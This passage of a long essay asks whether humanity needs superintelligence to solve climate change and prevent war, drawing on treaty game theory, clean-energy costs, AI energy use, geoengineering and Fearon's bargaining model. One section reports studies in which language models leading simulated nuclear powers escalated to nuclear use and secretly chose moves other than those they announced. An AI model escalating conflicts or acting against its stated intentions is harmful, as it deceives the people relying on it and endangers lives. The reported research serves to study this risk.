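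Delegates agreed on the outline of a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker than the measures they had approved before. The new rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would first have to comply in 2030. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that the head of the IMO, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that pushing the framework through at the expense of unity would make it harder to carry out later. He may be right, but the decision reflects the trade-off in Barrett's model between a treaty having more members and requiring more of them.

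Enforcement would be unusually easy in this case. Port officials can inspect any ship and detain it if it breaks IMO rules, so owners can't escape the rules by registering their ships in a country that stays out. The IMO cut the sulphur allowed in most ships' fuel from 3.5 percent to 0.5 percent in 2020, and the industry complied. A penalty on countries that supported the carbon price defeated it. Trade threats can break up a treaty as well as hold one together. In the example of the 100 countries, if a powerful outsider makes every country that joins lose 3, the penalty for staying out has to be more than 11.5 instead of 8.5.

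### Were the solved problems the easy ones?

Someone who thinks we need superintelligence can reply that people have solved only the easy problems. There is a lot of truth in this. Lead and much of the sulphur mostly harmed the countries that emitted them, and a rich country gained by banning CFCs whatever other countries did. None of these problems required governments to rebuild the world's energy system. If we solve the easiest problems first, the ones that remain will be harder, and past success will make us too optimistic about them.

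But these problems looked harder at the time. In 1987 companies had few proven substitutes for CFCs, and nobody knew for certain what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. Before the American sulphur market opened, forecasters expected permits to cost several times what they did. Once governments set a limit, companies had a reason to look for cheaper ways to meet it, and they found them. Starting to solve a problem can therefore make it easier. The claim that humanity has solved only easy problems also can't be refuted unless we have some way to tell which problems are hard before anyone solves them.

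Barrett's theory provides a rough standard for how hard a problem is. A problem is hard if a country loses more than it gains by acting alone, cutting pollution is expensive, and countries have no easy way to punish those who stay out of a treaty. By that standard, protecting the ozone layer was easy for the United States and considerably harder for India, and people solved both parts of the problem. Climate change is hard on all three counts, and three decades of treaties have slowed it but not stopped it.

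A superintelligence would probably have written a better Kyoto Protocol, but Barrett had published his analysis of why such treaties fail in 1994, three years before governments met in Kyoto, and they didn't use it. A version with real penalties would have been a better treaty, but fewer governments would have signed it. That fits Friedman's diagnosis and Scott Alexander's equally well.

The record shows that humanity can solve some global problems without superintelligence, including some that require nearly 200 governments to act. It doesn't show that we can solve climate change without it, and we can't learn much about war from environmental treaties. But the simple model predicts that nobody will cut emissions without a treaty that changes the incentives, and that prediction has been wrong. Anyone who argues that we need superintelligence because of climate change has to explain why projected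 warming has fallen since 2015 under a treaty with no penalties, and why it couldn't fall further in the same way.

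## Whether cheaper technology can replace cooperation

Projected warming has fallen since 2015 partly because clean energy has become much cheaper. Hassabis hopes AI will make it so cheap that countries no longer need to cooperate. But in the example of the 100 countries, a technology that becomes only somewhat cheaper can leave the world worse off.

### Why half price can be worse than full price

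In this kind of treaty model, the number of members in a stable treaty equals the cost of an emissions cut, rounded up to the next whole number (Karp and Simon, 2012, *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*). When a cut costs 9.5 units, the treaty has ten members. If engineers bring the cost down to 4.5, the treaty shrinks to five, because five members are then enough to make cutting worthwhile.

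| Cost of a cut | Countries that cut | Gain to the world |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 10 | 905 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 477.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 197 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 9,910 |

Halving the cost of a cut saves the five countries that stay in the treaty 5 units each, but the five that leave stop cutting, and the world loses 90.5 units for each of their cuts. The high cost had kept all ten members in the old treaty, because the treaty would have collapsed if any one of them had left. If a cut costs less than 1 unit, each country gains more from its own cut than it pays, so all 100 countries cut without a treaty.

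In reality the change would be less sudden, because countries differ. Solar power pays for itself in a sunny country that imports expensive fuel long before it does in a cloudy country with its own coal, so countries would switch one by one.

Karp and Simon also think economists have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from such models, because the result depends on how costs rise as a country cuts more of its emissions. In one of their examples, countries that burn coal can switch to solar power, which removes all their emissions, or to gas, which removes some. Suppose solar still costs 9.5, while gas removes 60 percent of a country's emissions for 0.65. With 22 members, a treaty does slightly better with gas, which gives each member 12.55 units against 12.5 for solar. With 23 members, solar is better, at 13.5 against 13.15. If one of the 23 leaves, the others switch back to gas and the leaver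 gets 13.2, less than the 13.5 it would get by staying. The option of using gas therefore raises the size of the stable treaty from ten members to 23.

However, a gas treaty with only two members is also stable, and nothing in the model ensures that countries end up with the larger one. If gas cost 0.75 instead of 0.65, the larger treaty would be unstable. Karp and Simon acknowledge that their large treaties can depend on small differences like this, so a government could hardly base its plans on such treaties.

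### Who pays for the breakthrough

Getting the cost below 1 takes research, which has its own free-rider problem. Once somebody makes clean energy cheap, every country can use it, including those that paid nothing for the research. Scott Barrett concluded in 2006 that treaties to develop and adopt breakthrough technologies would generally do no better than treaties to cut emissions. He made an exception for technologies with increasing returns, which become more worthwhile as more countries adopt them.

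Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, are more hopeful. In their model, more research makes the technology cheaper to adopt. Suppose research costing 5,000 units lowers the cost of a cut to 1, and every country is then willing to cut. If 100 countries share the research bill equally, each pays 50 for the research and 1 for its own cut, receives 100 in benefits, and ends up 49 ahead. A country that withholds its 50 leaves the research unfinished and loses that gain, so each has a selfish reason to pay.

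But if no other country is paying, there is no point in paying either, so the countries could also end up with no research at all. They are in the same position as the two friends looking for the right cathedral, which is much better than a prisoner's dilemma. The model also assumes that every country knows exactly how much research is necessary. In practice they don't, and a country that suspects 4,950 units would be enough may keep its 50.

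AI could help a great deal here by making research cheaper. Invention would replace cooperation if the whole programme cost less than 99 units. At that price, a single country would gain by paying for all of it, because the other 99 would then adopt the technology for their own reasons.

### How solar panels and batteries became cheap

Germany paid for much of the world's breakthrough in cheap solar power. Engineers at Bell Labs in the United States made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for decades solar cells were too expensive for much besides satellites and remote equipment. In 2000 the German parliament guaranteed people who installed solar panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years. Other electricity customers covered the cost, and by the mid-2010s they were paying more than €20 billion a year to support renewable energy. Chinese manufacturers built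 enormous factories to meet the demand. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new large solar plants was about 90 percent cheaper in 2023 than in 2010.

Lithium-ion batteries became cheap in much the same way, though demand came first from phones and laptops and only later from subsidised electric cars. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) reports that battery packs still cost 92 percent less than in 2010, after inflation.

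Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik at MIT studied why solar panels became cheaper between 1980 and 2012. They broke the cost of a panel down into factors such as the amount of silicon and the efficiency of the cells, and traced each improvement to its cause. Public and private research mattered most over the whole period, but after 2001 savings from larger factories became nearly as important. In a later study, Trancik and other colleagues attributed more than half of the fall in battery costs to research, mostly on chemistry and materials.

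The discoveries behind cheap solar panels are hard to separate from policy. Governments paid for much of the early research, and companies did a lot of the rest because they expected subsidies to bring them customers. A superintelligent inventor might have reached today's designs decades earlier, but panels would still have needed large factories to become cheap, and nobody would have built those without expecting to sell the panels.

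No treaty required Germany to subsidize solar power. Its politicians wanted to replace nuclear power and create jobs at home, and the rest of the world got cheap panels as a result. The case supports the view that domestic politics matters more than free riding. It also suggests that making clean technology cheaper still depends on some government being willing to pay.

Governments can also make clean technology more expensive. In 2026 the average price of a battery pack rose 5 percent to $117 per kilowatt-hour of storage, only the second annual increase since the research firm BloombergNEF began its survey in 2010. One cause was demand for batteries that store electricity for the grid, according to Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. BloombergNEF expects global energy storage deployments to grow 45 percent in 2026, according to Colthorpe (2026),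 in *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year 'growth surge' in 2026*.

Trade policy was another cause. According to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026), packs cost more in North America ($145 per kWh) than in China ($88) because of tariffs, taxes and the expense of building new supply chains. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027. The technology to make batteries at Chinese prices already existed in 2026, but Americans needed a different trade policy to get those prices.

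### What AI might save

Nicholas Stern led the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Green and intelligent* that AI could cut annual greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035.

| Sector | Low estimate (billion tonnes) | High estimate (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9 | 3.0 |
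| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 3.2 | 5.4 |

Stern and colleagues predicted how quickly people would adopt a technology by rating how affordable, attractive and accessible it is, with five grades for each. They used the history of similar technologies to turn each of the 125 possible combinations of grades into a market share. They then judged how much AI would improve the grades by 2035, so the answer depends heavily on their judgement. In the most ambitious version, AI finds alternative proteins that taste good and cost no more than meat and dairy, and these take 27 to 50 percent of the market instead of 8 to 14 percent. More than half of the top estimate depends on what people choose to eat.

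For electricity, the saving comes from using solar and wind farms better. Stern and colleagues assume that AI could raise the output of a given set of panels and turbines by up to 20 percent by improving forecasts and managing batteries and demand better. That is a large gain, since AI can't increase the amount of sun or wind. They expect AI to barely speed up the adoption of solar and wind power, because both are already cheap and attractive. This fits Dotson's view that something other than the technology is holding them back.

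Countries' pledges for 2035 would leave annual emissions roughly 17 to 20 billion tonnes above the level that would bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. Based on figures from Stern and colleagues, AI would close between a sixth and a third of that gap. They looked at only three sectors, so the true potential could be larger, but they also left out any tendency for people to use more of something as it gets more efficient.

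The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has a lower estimate than Stern's, partly because it leaves out food. The IEA's *AI and climate change* (April 2025) estimates that existing uses of AI would save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings adopted them widely. That is about 5 percent of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The IEA took the savings from particular uses and assumed that those uses would spread. For example, better control of heating and cooling saves about 10 percent of a building's energy, and better routes and driving save 5 to 10 percent of a vehicle's.

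The IEA says there is "no momentum" that would ensure such wide adoption, without which the effect could be marginal. Energy companies surveyed for the IEA's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. A more capable AI might need fewer skilled people to install it, but it would still need data, and open-data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption.

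The AI industry's own claims deserve more suspicion. Microsoft and the consultancy PwC estimated that AI could cut emissions by 1 to 2.5 billion tonnes a year by 2030, and Google and the consultancy BCG estimated 2.6 to 5.3 billion. Stern and colleagues object that the companies behind these studies sell AI and don't fully explain their methods. The objection is fair, but Stern's group doesn't publish its own data either. The data are held by Systemiq, a consultancy that employs six of the group's eight authors.

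In early 2026, the climate analyst Ketan Joshi checked 154 statements about AI's benefits for the climate. Only about a quarter cited academic research, and more than a third cited nothing. He found no case in which a popular chatbot had led to a large, verifiable cut in emissions. Critics of the industry commissioned the study, but it is easy to check whether a claim has a citation.

All these forecasts may still be too low, because they largely leave out the discoveries Hassabis is counting on AI to make. The IEA excludes any such discoveries, and Stern and colleagues consider only the kind of AI that existed when they wrote, before it was solving famous problems in mathematics. They cite an older IEA estimate that almost half of the cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. The IEA lowered that to about 35 percent in 2023,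 as some of them reached the market, but much remains to be invented. Someone then has to make and test whatever AI proposes. Google DeepMind's GNoME has already identified more than two million crystals that might exist, far more than laboratories can try.

### What AI uses

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and much of the internet, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's 2026 update. That is about 1.7 percent of the world total of 28,600 terawatt-hours in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centres' electricity use grew by 17 percent that year, and use by those built mainly for AI grew by 50 percent. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. Its forecast draws on satellite tracking of construction and allows for shortages of chips,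 turbines and grid connections.

Hattiangadi and colleagues write that AI will account for 3 percent of global energy consumption by 2030. That looks too high unless they mean electricity. The IEA's projection for every data centre in the world comes to less than 1 percent of total energy use, which includes petrol and gas.

In its 2025 report, the IEA estimated that generating electricity for data centres emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The agency now expects about 350 million tonnes in 2035. Stern and colleagues give a much higher range of 400 million to 1.6 billion tonnes. They multiply several scenarios for data centres' electricity use by several for the grid's emissions per unit of electricity, and assume that electricity use keeps growing after 2030 as fast as before.

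On the IEA's figures, AI could cut carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 by four times as much as data centres emit. If AI achieved only a quarter of that cut, the two would cancel out. The emissions are much more certain than the cuts, because companies are already building the data centres. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* makes a similar point in its title.

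Efficiency gains won't necessarily keep AI's electricity use down. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, but making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text answer. AI could also speed up economic growth. The IEA estimates that this would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035, while AI could save about 3 percent if companies adopted it widely. At the upper end, the extra growth would use up the whole saving.

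How much harm data centres' electricity use does depends on how the power is generated. Dotson reports modelling by his organisation in which gas meets most of the new demand from American data centres under current policies, while solar and wind could meet most of it under better ones. He also points out that most of this computing has nothing to do with the climate. Marcus similarly argued in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that chatbots consume the power while more specialised AI is more likely to help. That distinction is less clear now that general-purpose models do scientific research, but people still mostly use them for other things.

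### What invention leaves undone

Solar panels have been cheap for years, yet the world's power stations emit about as much as ever. IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report* says renewable generation will grow by about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year until 2030, with solar providing more than 60 percent of the growth. But REGlobal, summarising the same IEA forecast, says electricity demand will grow by 3.6 percent a year, which is also about 1,000 terawatt-hours. Emissions from electricity therefore stay roughly level rather than falling, and coal remains the largest single source in 2030. Without cheap solar, emissions would probably be rising fast.

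An existing coal plant is harder to undercut on price than a new one. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, half for construction and half for fuel and upkeep, and solar power with batteries costs 5 cents. A company choosing on cost would not build the coal plant. But if the plant already exists, the construction money is spent, and its owner can keep producing electricity for 3 cents. Solar has to fall below that price, or the government has to step in, before the plant closes.

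Clean power also has to reach its customers. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports waits of years for transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and have the best AI in the world, yet they face the same waits. Some are installing gas turbines next to their data centres to avoid waiting for a connection, but turbines are also in short supply. If intelligence and money were enough to get a power line approved and built quickly, these companies would have done it. AI can still get more out of the existing grid, and a government could shorten some of the waits by changing the rules.

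Oil producers can respond to competition by lowering their prices. If a barrel costs $15 to pump and sells for $70, electric cars that reduce demand may push the price down to $40, but the producer still makes $25 on each barrel. Somebody will buy it at that price, perhaps in a country with few electric cars. To keep the oil in the ground, the alternative has to push the price below $15.

People may also respond to more efficient technology by using more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. If software cuts a car's fuel use per mile by 10 percent and its owner drives 12 percent further, the car burns slightly more fuel than before. The IEA warns that self-driving cars could cancel some of AI's savings by drawing passengers away from trains and buses.

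A carbon tax would make old coal plants more expensive to run. It would also keep petrol from becoming too cheap when oil prices fall, which would discourage extra driving. Cheap alternatives make such a tax easier to pass, but it remains necessary until clean energy costs less than fossil fuels at their cheapest.

### When one country can act alone

Solar geoengineering is so cheap that it reverses the usual problem of cooperation. It would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines did this and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year for its first fifteen years, an amount dozens of governments could afford.

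Finus and Furini (2022) describe solar geoengineering as a relatively cheap quick fix with uncertain risks. It leaves the carbon dioxide in the air and could have unpredictable side effects, such as changes in rainfall.

Suppose one hot country spends 2 units on spraying and gets 10 units of relief, but the spraying disrupts the rains in 60 other countries and does 1 unit of harm to each. The hot country gains 8 units, so it goes ahead, even though the world as a whole loses 52. Countries cut emissions too little because most of the benefit goes to others. Spraying has the opposite problem, since a country will do too much of it when most of the harm falls elsewhere. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free driver" problem, because the country that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone.

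A treaty would have to restrain the country that wants to act, and the other countries might disagree about how much cooling to allow. In 2022 a small American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico without asking the government, which announced a ban in response. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but a large country could release enough to do so, and its neighbours might not be able to stop it.

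Stopping the spraying could also be dangerous. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. If a war interrupted the spraying after several decades, most of the warming it had prevented would occur within years. Countries might therefore need to cooperate for generations to keep the spraying going safely, even though one country can start it alone.

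Finus and Furini ask whether the option of solar geoengineering would lead countries to cut their emissions less. It might, because governments could count on a cheap way to cool the planet later. But a country that fears spraying would disrupt its rainfall might cut emissions more, to keep its neighbours from getting hot enough to start.

A superintelligence could probably predict the side effects far better than we can, which would help because much of the danger comes from not knowing them. But a perfect forecast could make disputes between governments worse. They would know exactly who would gain and lose at each temperature, and would have to agree on which places would lose rainfall.

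## Whether more intelligence would prevent wars

Countries that disagree about who should lose rainfall might fight over it, and countries already fight over many other things. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 65 conflicts in 2025 in which at least one side was a government, the most since 1946. Eight were between countries, up from four the year before. Most of the others were between a government and rebels within its own country.

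Rustad puts the deaths at more than 255,000. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which collects the data, puts them at about 244,600, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). Even the lower figure is the highest since 1994. Much of the killing took place in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. But fighting between groups such as drug cartels killed about 14,500 people, the fewest since 2013, Gunnarsson (2026) reports in *UCDP*.

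These figures leave out the wars that didn't happen. Christopher Blattman, who studies conflict at the University of Chicago, points out in *Why We Fight* (2022) that most rivals, even those that hate each other, avoid war because it would do them too much damage. We therefore need to know why rivals sometimes fight anyway, and whether more intelligence would help.

### Why war is a puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses a simple model to show why there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to war.

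Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 1. Both think A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is worth 0.5 to A (0.6 − 0.1) and 0.3 to B (0.4 − 0.1), so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width equals their combined losses from fighting. The result assumes that they can divide the territory and that neither likes gambling for its own sake.

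Fearon considers it incomplete to explain war, as people often do, by the lack of a world government to stop it. This explains why countries are free to fight but not why they would choose something so wasteful. He finds two explanations convincing for why sensible leaders fail to reach a bargain instead: private information, which each side has reason to hide or misstate, and the commitment problem.

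### When each side hides its strength

The bargaining range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win.

| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | No |

A deal is possible as long as A's estimate is no more than 0.2 above B's. Even an imperfect forecaster could therefore prevent the war in the last row by bringing the two estimates close enough together.

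Whether a superintelligent AI could help prevent a war depends on why the two governments disagree about how the war would go. If both have the same facts but their analysts draw different conclusions because war is complicated, a much better forecaster that both trusted could help a great deal. It would help less if nationalism had convinced a leader that his soldiers were braver than the enemy's, since he might ignore the forecast. The hardest case is when each side has secrets.

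In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better spies and knew how far its own army had improved. The Japanese government was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia made no real concessions because it thought Japan wouldn't dare to fight. Japan couldn't correct this mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts and explaining how it planned to win would have helped them stop the plan.

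Japan's superior military intelligence helped it win the war with Russia but did not prevent it. If only one government had a superhuman forecaster, it too might become more confident while its rival remained ignorant. An AI auditor like the one Forethought proposes could, in principle, inspect both armies and announce only the odds of victory. But if the Russians had learned that the odds were even, they could have sent more troops east before the fighting began, so Japan would have had good reason to refuse the inspection.

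Asking the other side doesn't work either, because a country gains by sounding ready to fight whether or not it is. In July 1914 the German secretary of state wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany already expected bluster, so the warning had little effect. To be believed, a country has to do something costly, such as mobilising its army, which can itself bring war closer.

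Leaders may also risk war deliberately. Suppose both sides agree that A's chance of winning is 0.6, but A doesn't know how much war would harm B. A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the harm would equal 0.3 of the territory's value, in which case B would concede up to 0.9 of the territory. Otherwise the harm would equal 0.1, and B would concede only up to 0.7. A can demand 0.7 without risking war. If it demands 0.9, it has a three-in-four chance of getting that and otherwise fights a war worth 0.5 to it, for an average of 0.8. A therefore makes the larger demand and accepts a 25 percent risk of war.

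If AI made A 95 percent sure that B would give in, the risk of war would fall to 5 percent. But B has a strong incentive to try to fool the AI, and economists have proved limits on what any mediator can achieve when the parties can lie.

### When promises will not last

Better information can't solve a commitment problem, in which one side can't be trusted to keep a deal. Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. Both know that B would win a war with probability 0.5 today but, because A is growing stronger, only 0.2 in a year. War now is worth 0.4 to B. In a year, war will be worth 0.7 to A, so A will then concede no more than 0.3. A can promise today to leave B 0.4 for ever, but both know that A will have reason to break the promise, so B may prefer to fight now.

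Even if A gave B the entire territory for one year, B would hold at most 0.3 of it for the next nineteen. Its average share would then be at most 0.335, which is still less than 0.4. B therefore attacks, although neither side has made a mistake.

In cases like this, Fearon says, the weakening country fears the peace it will have to accept later, and it may not expect to be attacked at all. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If Taylor was even roughly right, excellent forecasting could have done harm as well as good, by alerting a government to a decline it hadn't foreseen and so giving it a reason to attack early.

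Fearon suggests that a rising country may gain by limiting its own new strength, because doing so could prevent an attack. If A limited its forces so that B's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, A would later be willing to concede up to 0.5, and B might prefer peace. But B has to be able to check that A is keeping to the limit, which a good monitor could make possible. Some sources of strength, such as a growing population, are also hard to limit by treaty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to the race to build AI.

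An advantage to striking first makes trust even harder. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. A would accept peace only if it got at least 0.65 of the territory, but B would attack rather than leave A more than 0.55. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself, but it leaves less room for a settlement when something else goes wrong. AI could reduce the advantage of a surprise attack by improving early warning, or increase it by finding the enemy's hidden missiles.

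Civil wars have their own commitment problem, because a peace deal usually requires the rebels to give up their weapons, and the government can then break its promises. The political scientist Barbara Walter argued in 1997 that such deals mostly hold when outside countries guarantee them. AI could monitor troops and weapons, but other governments would still have to decide to send peacekeepers.

### Thrones, shrines and leaders who don't pay

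A third explanation, which Fearon finds weaker, is that some things are hard to share, such as a throne or a holy site. If A and B couldn't divide their territory, they could draw lots for it, with a 0.6 chance of A winning. On average A would get 0.6 and B 0.4, which is better for both than war. According to Fearon, Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing, while fighting would still be worth 0.3 to it. A mediator who proposes a lottery can't make the loser accept the result.

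Countries can usually overcome the difficulty by paying each other or trading concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley considered buying Cuba to avoid a war with Spain. An inventive AI mediator could be very useful in finding such trades, but nationalism limits how many of them governments can accept. Kings once sold provinces quite freely, but few modern governments would survive doing so.

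So far the examples have treated each country as a single person. Fearon does this on purpose, although he thinks it matters a lot in practice that some leaders enjoy the benefits of war while other people suffer the costs. Blattman counts such leaders among the main causes of war. Suppose A's ruler personally bears a cost of only 0.02 and expects the war to keep him in power, which is worth another 0.15 to him. He then won't settle for less than 0.73 (0.6 − 0.02 + 0.15), which is more than the 0.7 that B will concede.

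A forecaster would only confirm what this ruler already believes. *The puzzle of war*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that peace depends partly on better institutions and constraints on leaders. AI might help voters or journalists expose the harm a war would do them. It might also free a ruler from some of those constraints, because a government that fights with machines has fewer soldiers' families to answer to.

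### Counting warheads

Monitoring has a long and partly good record in arms control. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700, with each side inspecting the other. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. American monitoring was good enough to detect a suspected violation, but it didn't get Russia to comply.

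New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, note that the two countries then had no such limit for the first time in decades, apart from a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better deal that included China. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that the two governments were not talking about it.

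China has little reason to join. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen in November and promised to discuss nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals. Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

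Better technology for counting missiles would not have saved New START, because the United States and Russia lacked a deal that both wanted. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and Russia refused to restart them during its war in Ukraine.

Monitoring would matter much more if countries cut their nuclear arsenals very deeply. A country that hides 50 warheads when the limit is 1,550 adds about 3 percent to its arsenal. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that a country needs only "about ten." If that were the limit, hiding 50 would give a country six times as many warheads as its rival. Nobody would agree to such a limit without a monitor that could find nearly every warhead, and a superintelligence might be able to provide one. The monitor would have to keep the warheads' locations secret, because an enemy could use them to destroy a country's last ten.

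### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how existing AI systems behave in imaginary wars, which helps to show whether skill at strategy brings restraint with it.

In each simulation in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of a single language model ran eight invented countries for 14 days. Most of the models tested escalated, often suddenly, and a few occasionally used nuclear weapons. Those models are now long out of date, and the invented world was very simple.

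In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. In every game about a rising power and a declining one, the models' reasoning favored acting before the balance shifted, as B's does in the example. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, twice because the simulation's random accidents turned a lesser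 move into a full attack.

The models often predicted each other's moves well, but this skill didn't determine whether the crisis ended peacefully. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000, and it beat both rivals every time by escalating further than they would. When two copies of Claude played, each found the other's threats highly believable, but they still used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other's signals, and they got through 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. However, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when a deadline meant certain defeat.

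The rules of the game explain part of this. Territory moved towards whichever side escalated further, and a side that gained enough of it won outright. A player that looked for a fair compromise was therefore likely to lose, whereas in Fearon's account both sides gain by compromising. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. His results are better evidence that these models will escalate when the rules reward it than that intelligent agents fail to find peaceful bargains.

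A larger test found less support for nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written, multiple-choice scenarios with real countries as the main actors. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. These figures aren't directly comparable with Payne's 95 percent, which is the share of games in which either side used nuclear weapons at least once.

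The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about a crisis five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Newer models may be more consistent, but a president would want to know whether they are before asking one for advice.

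### AI in peace talks and in war

Mediators have used AI mainly to listen to more people. In 2020 the UN mission in Libya began holding online discussions with up to a thousand Libyans at a time, using software that grouped their answers as they came in. The warring sides signed a ceasefire that October, but by then they had fought to a stalemate, so it is hard to give the software much credit. Knowing what the public wanted didn't make rival leaders agree to a vote they might lose, and the elections planned for December 2021 never took place.

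Armies are using AI on a much larger scale. In February 2026, the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an American military system with Palantir software, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

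The school strike shows that faster targeting doesn't guarantee better judgement. But AI could make war more likely even if it never hit the wrong building. If it cut A's losses from fighting from 0.1 to 0.02, A would no longer accept less than 0.58 of the territory. The bargaining range would shrink from 0.2 to 0.12, so a smaller disagreement about the odds of winning would be enough to cause a war.

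### Would abundance remove the motives for war?

Fearon's model supports part of Hassabis's hope that an end to scarcity, which he called "radical abundance" in Wired in 2025, would make conflict less likely. In the model, the cost of war is a share of the prize's value. Suppose A and B are fighting over a river worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10, or 0.1 of the prize. If cheap desalination cut the river's value to 20, the same war would cost each side 0.5 of the prize. Even if A put its chance of winning at 0.8 and B put A's chance at 0.4, both would now prefer any split that gave A between 0.3 and 0.9 of the river over fighting.

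Some past wars might have gone differently if cheap fusion power had existed. Fearon interprets the American-led war over Kuwait in 1991 as an attempt to stop Iraq from controlling so much oil that it could dictate terms to the countries that depended on it. With fusion power, nobody would have needed to fear that.

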